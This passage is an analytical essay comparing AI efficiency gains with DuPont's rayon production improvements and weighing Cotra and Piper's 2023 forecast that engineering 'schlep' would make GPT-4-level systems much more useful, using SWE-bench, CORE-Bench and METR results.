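The closest AI equivalent is the falling cost of a given ability, which Epoch AI estimates drops by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. Reusing earlier computation, shortening a model's reasoning and keeping chips busy all resemble adjustments to a production line. Hollander's result makes it quite believable that such changes add up to a large saving.

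The DuPont case is much weaker evidence about new abilities than about falling costs. DuPont was making a known product more cheaply, and small savings in a rayon plant, however many, would not have produced nylon. AI developers hope that better engineering will let systems do work they could not do before. Sometimes it does, as when a harness makes each step reliable enough for an agent to finish a long task, but a lower cost per answer does not show that a system has gained a new ability.

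Factory improvements also stayed useful for longer. An engineer who adjusted a spinning machine could benefit from the change for years, while a new model may make a carefully tuned prompt useless within months. But AI has one advantage over rayon, because a better coding agent can help build its successor, whereas cheaper fibre did nothing to help DuPont's engineers design their next improvement. Experience in rayon plants can't show how strong that feedback will be.

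### The 2023 forecast so far

Cotra and Piper predicted in 2023 that schlep (tedious engineering work) could make systems built on GPT-4-level models much more useful within five years, even if nobody trained a larger model. The forecast runs until 2028, but the scenario without larger models never happened. Developers kept training stronger models and had little reason to keep building software for GPT-4.

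The results from GPT-4's own time are partly favourable. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) notes that the model solved 2.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software repairs, with an early harness that retrieved relevant files, and 28.3% with a later harness called CodeR. GPT-4o, a later version, solved 6.7% of the hard tasks on CORE-Bench in AutoGPT and 21.5% in a specialised harness. Part of each difference comes from a weak starting point, but software clearly made models of that level far better at some jobs.

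Even after the number of repairs rose tenfold, more than 70% of the problems remained unsolved. METR's more careful work on GPT-4 in 2024 gained only 8 points over a basic agent on a wider range of tasks. The forecast was also about usefulness, and in METR's early-2025 trial, a full coding agent slowed experienced developers down even with Claude models stronger than GPT-4.

Whether Cotra and Piper's forecast was right depends most on whether reasoning training counts as "schlep", by which they meant unglamorous engineering. OpenAI's first reasoning model did much better than GPT-4o on science questions with little extra training compute. If reasoning training counts as a modest addition to a GPT-4-level model, the forecast came true within two years. But Epoch AI classes it as a major invention. If only unglamorous engineering counts, the forecast has come true for some coding and research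 tasks, but its broader claim remains untested.
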